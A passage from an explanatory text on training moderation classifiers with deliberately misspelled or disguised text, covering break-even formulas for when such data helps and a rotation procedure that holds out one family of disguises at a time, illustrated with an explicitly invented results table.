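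To isolate the effect of including altered spellings, a developer has to compare two models that differ only in the spelling of their training text. On long reviews, the 1.2-point loss on clean text came from replacing BERT's tokenizer, since the letter reader did slightly worse still when trained on clean text alone. In Srivastava and Chiang's results for another task, labelling the details in a user's request, the score on standard German fell from 30.8 to 28.6 after training on altered text. But further training on clean text also lowered it, to 28.7, so the altered spellings themselves accounted for only 0.1 of the 2.2-point drop.

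The formula treats all errors as equally bad. If an error on an altered input costs w times as much as one on a clean input, the condition becomes

p > c / (c + w · g)

With w = 5 and the earlier values, the break-even share falls from 6.5% to 1.4%. A moderator might choose a high w if the main worry is missing disguised threats, or a w below 1 if it is deleting innocent posts. When the clean loss is zero or negative, as in the Korean experiment, including altered spellings is worthwhile at any share.

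### Rotating the held-out family

A developer who trains on every known family of altered spellings gets the best filter for those families but can no longer tell how it will handle a new one. Rotation is one way around this problem. The procedure below uses four example families: keyboard slips, look-alike symbols, missing vowels and spaced-out letters.

1. Train one model on clean text only, as a baseline.
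2. Train a model on clean text plus three of the families, and test it on the fourth.
3. Repeat step 2 until each family has been the one left out, which takes four models.
4. Train the model for deployment on clean text plus all four families.

The table shows what the results might look like, with invented accuracies in percent.

| Test | Clean training only | The other three families in training | All four in training |
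|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard slips | 70 | 82 | 86 |
| Look-alike symbols | 56 | 60 | 84 |
| Missing vowels | 62 | 74 | 80 |
| Spaced-out letters | 40 | 40 | 78 |
| Average | 57 | 64 | 82 |

Including a family of altered spellings in the training data raises accuracy on that family by 25 points on average, while training on the other three raises it by 7. The 7-point gain is the better forecast for new families. The break-even rule should account for both gains. If c is 0.7 points, the break-even share is 2.7% when all altered inputs come from the four known families (g = 25), 9.1% when they all come from new ones (g = 7), and 4.2% for an even mixture (g = 16).

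The separate rows matter as much as the average. In this example, training on the other families does not help with spaced-out letters, so a new disguise that changes where words begin and end might defeat the filter completely. Real results can be as uneven. In Eger and Benz's tests, training on the other families gave between a quarter and three quarters of the benefit of training on the test family, depending on the task.

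The developer should remove overlapping families from the training data together and test on words that weren't altered in training. Scores on the left-out families shouldn't be used both to choose training settings and as the forecast, because the settings will suit those four families. A small collection of recent human spellings, set aside at the start and used once at the end, gives a fairer check.

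Rotation needs six training runs for four families, which is practical for a classifier but not for pretraining a large language model. Rotating the families in a short additional training stage takes less compute. Kojima and colleagues ran each of their experiments on a single server and updated only a small set of added weights. Each family is then held out of the additional training only, so the results show what that stage adds to whatever the model had already learned from the web.
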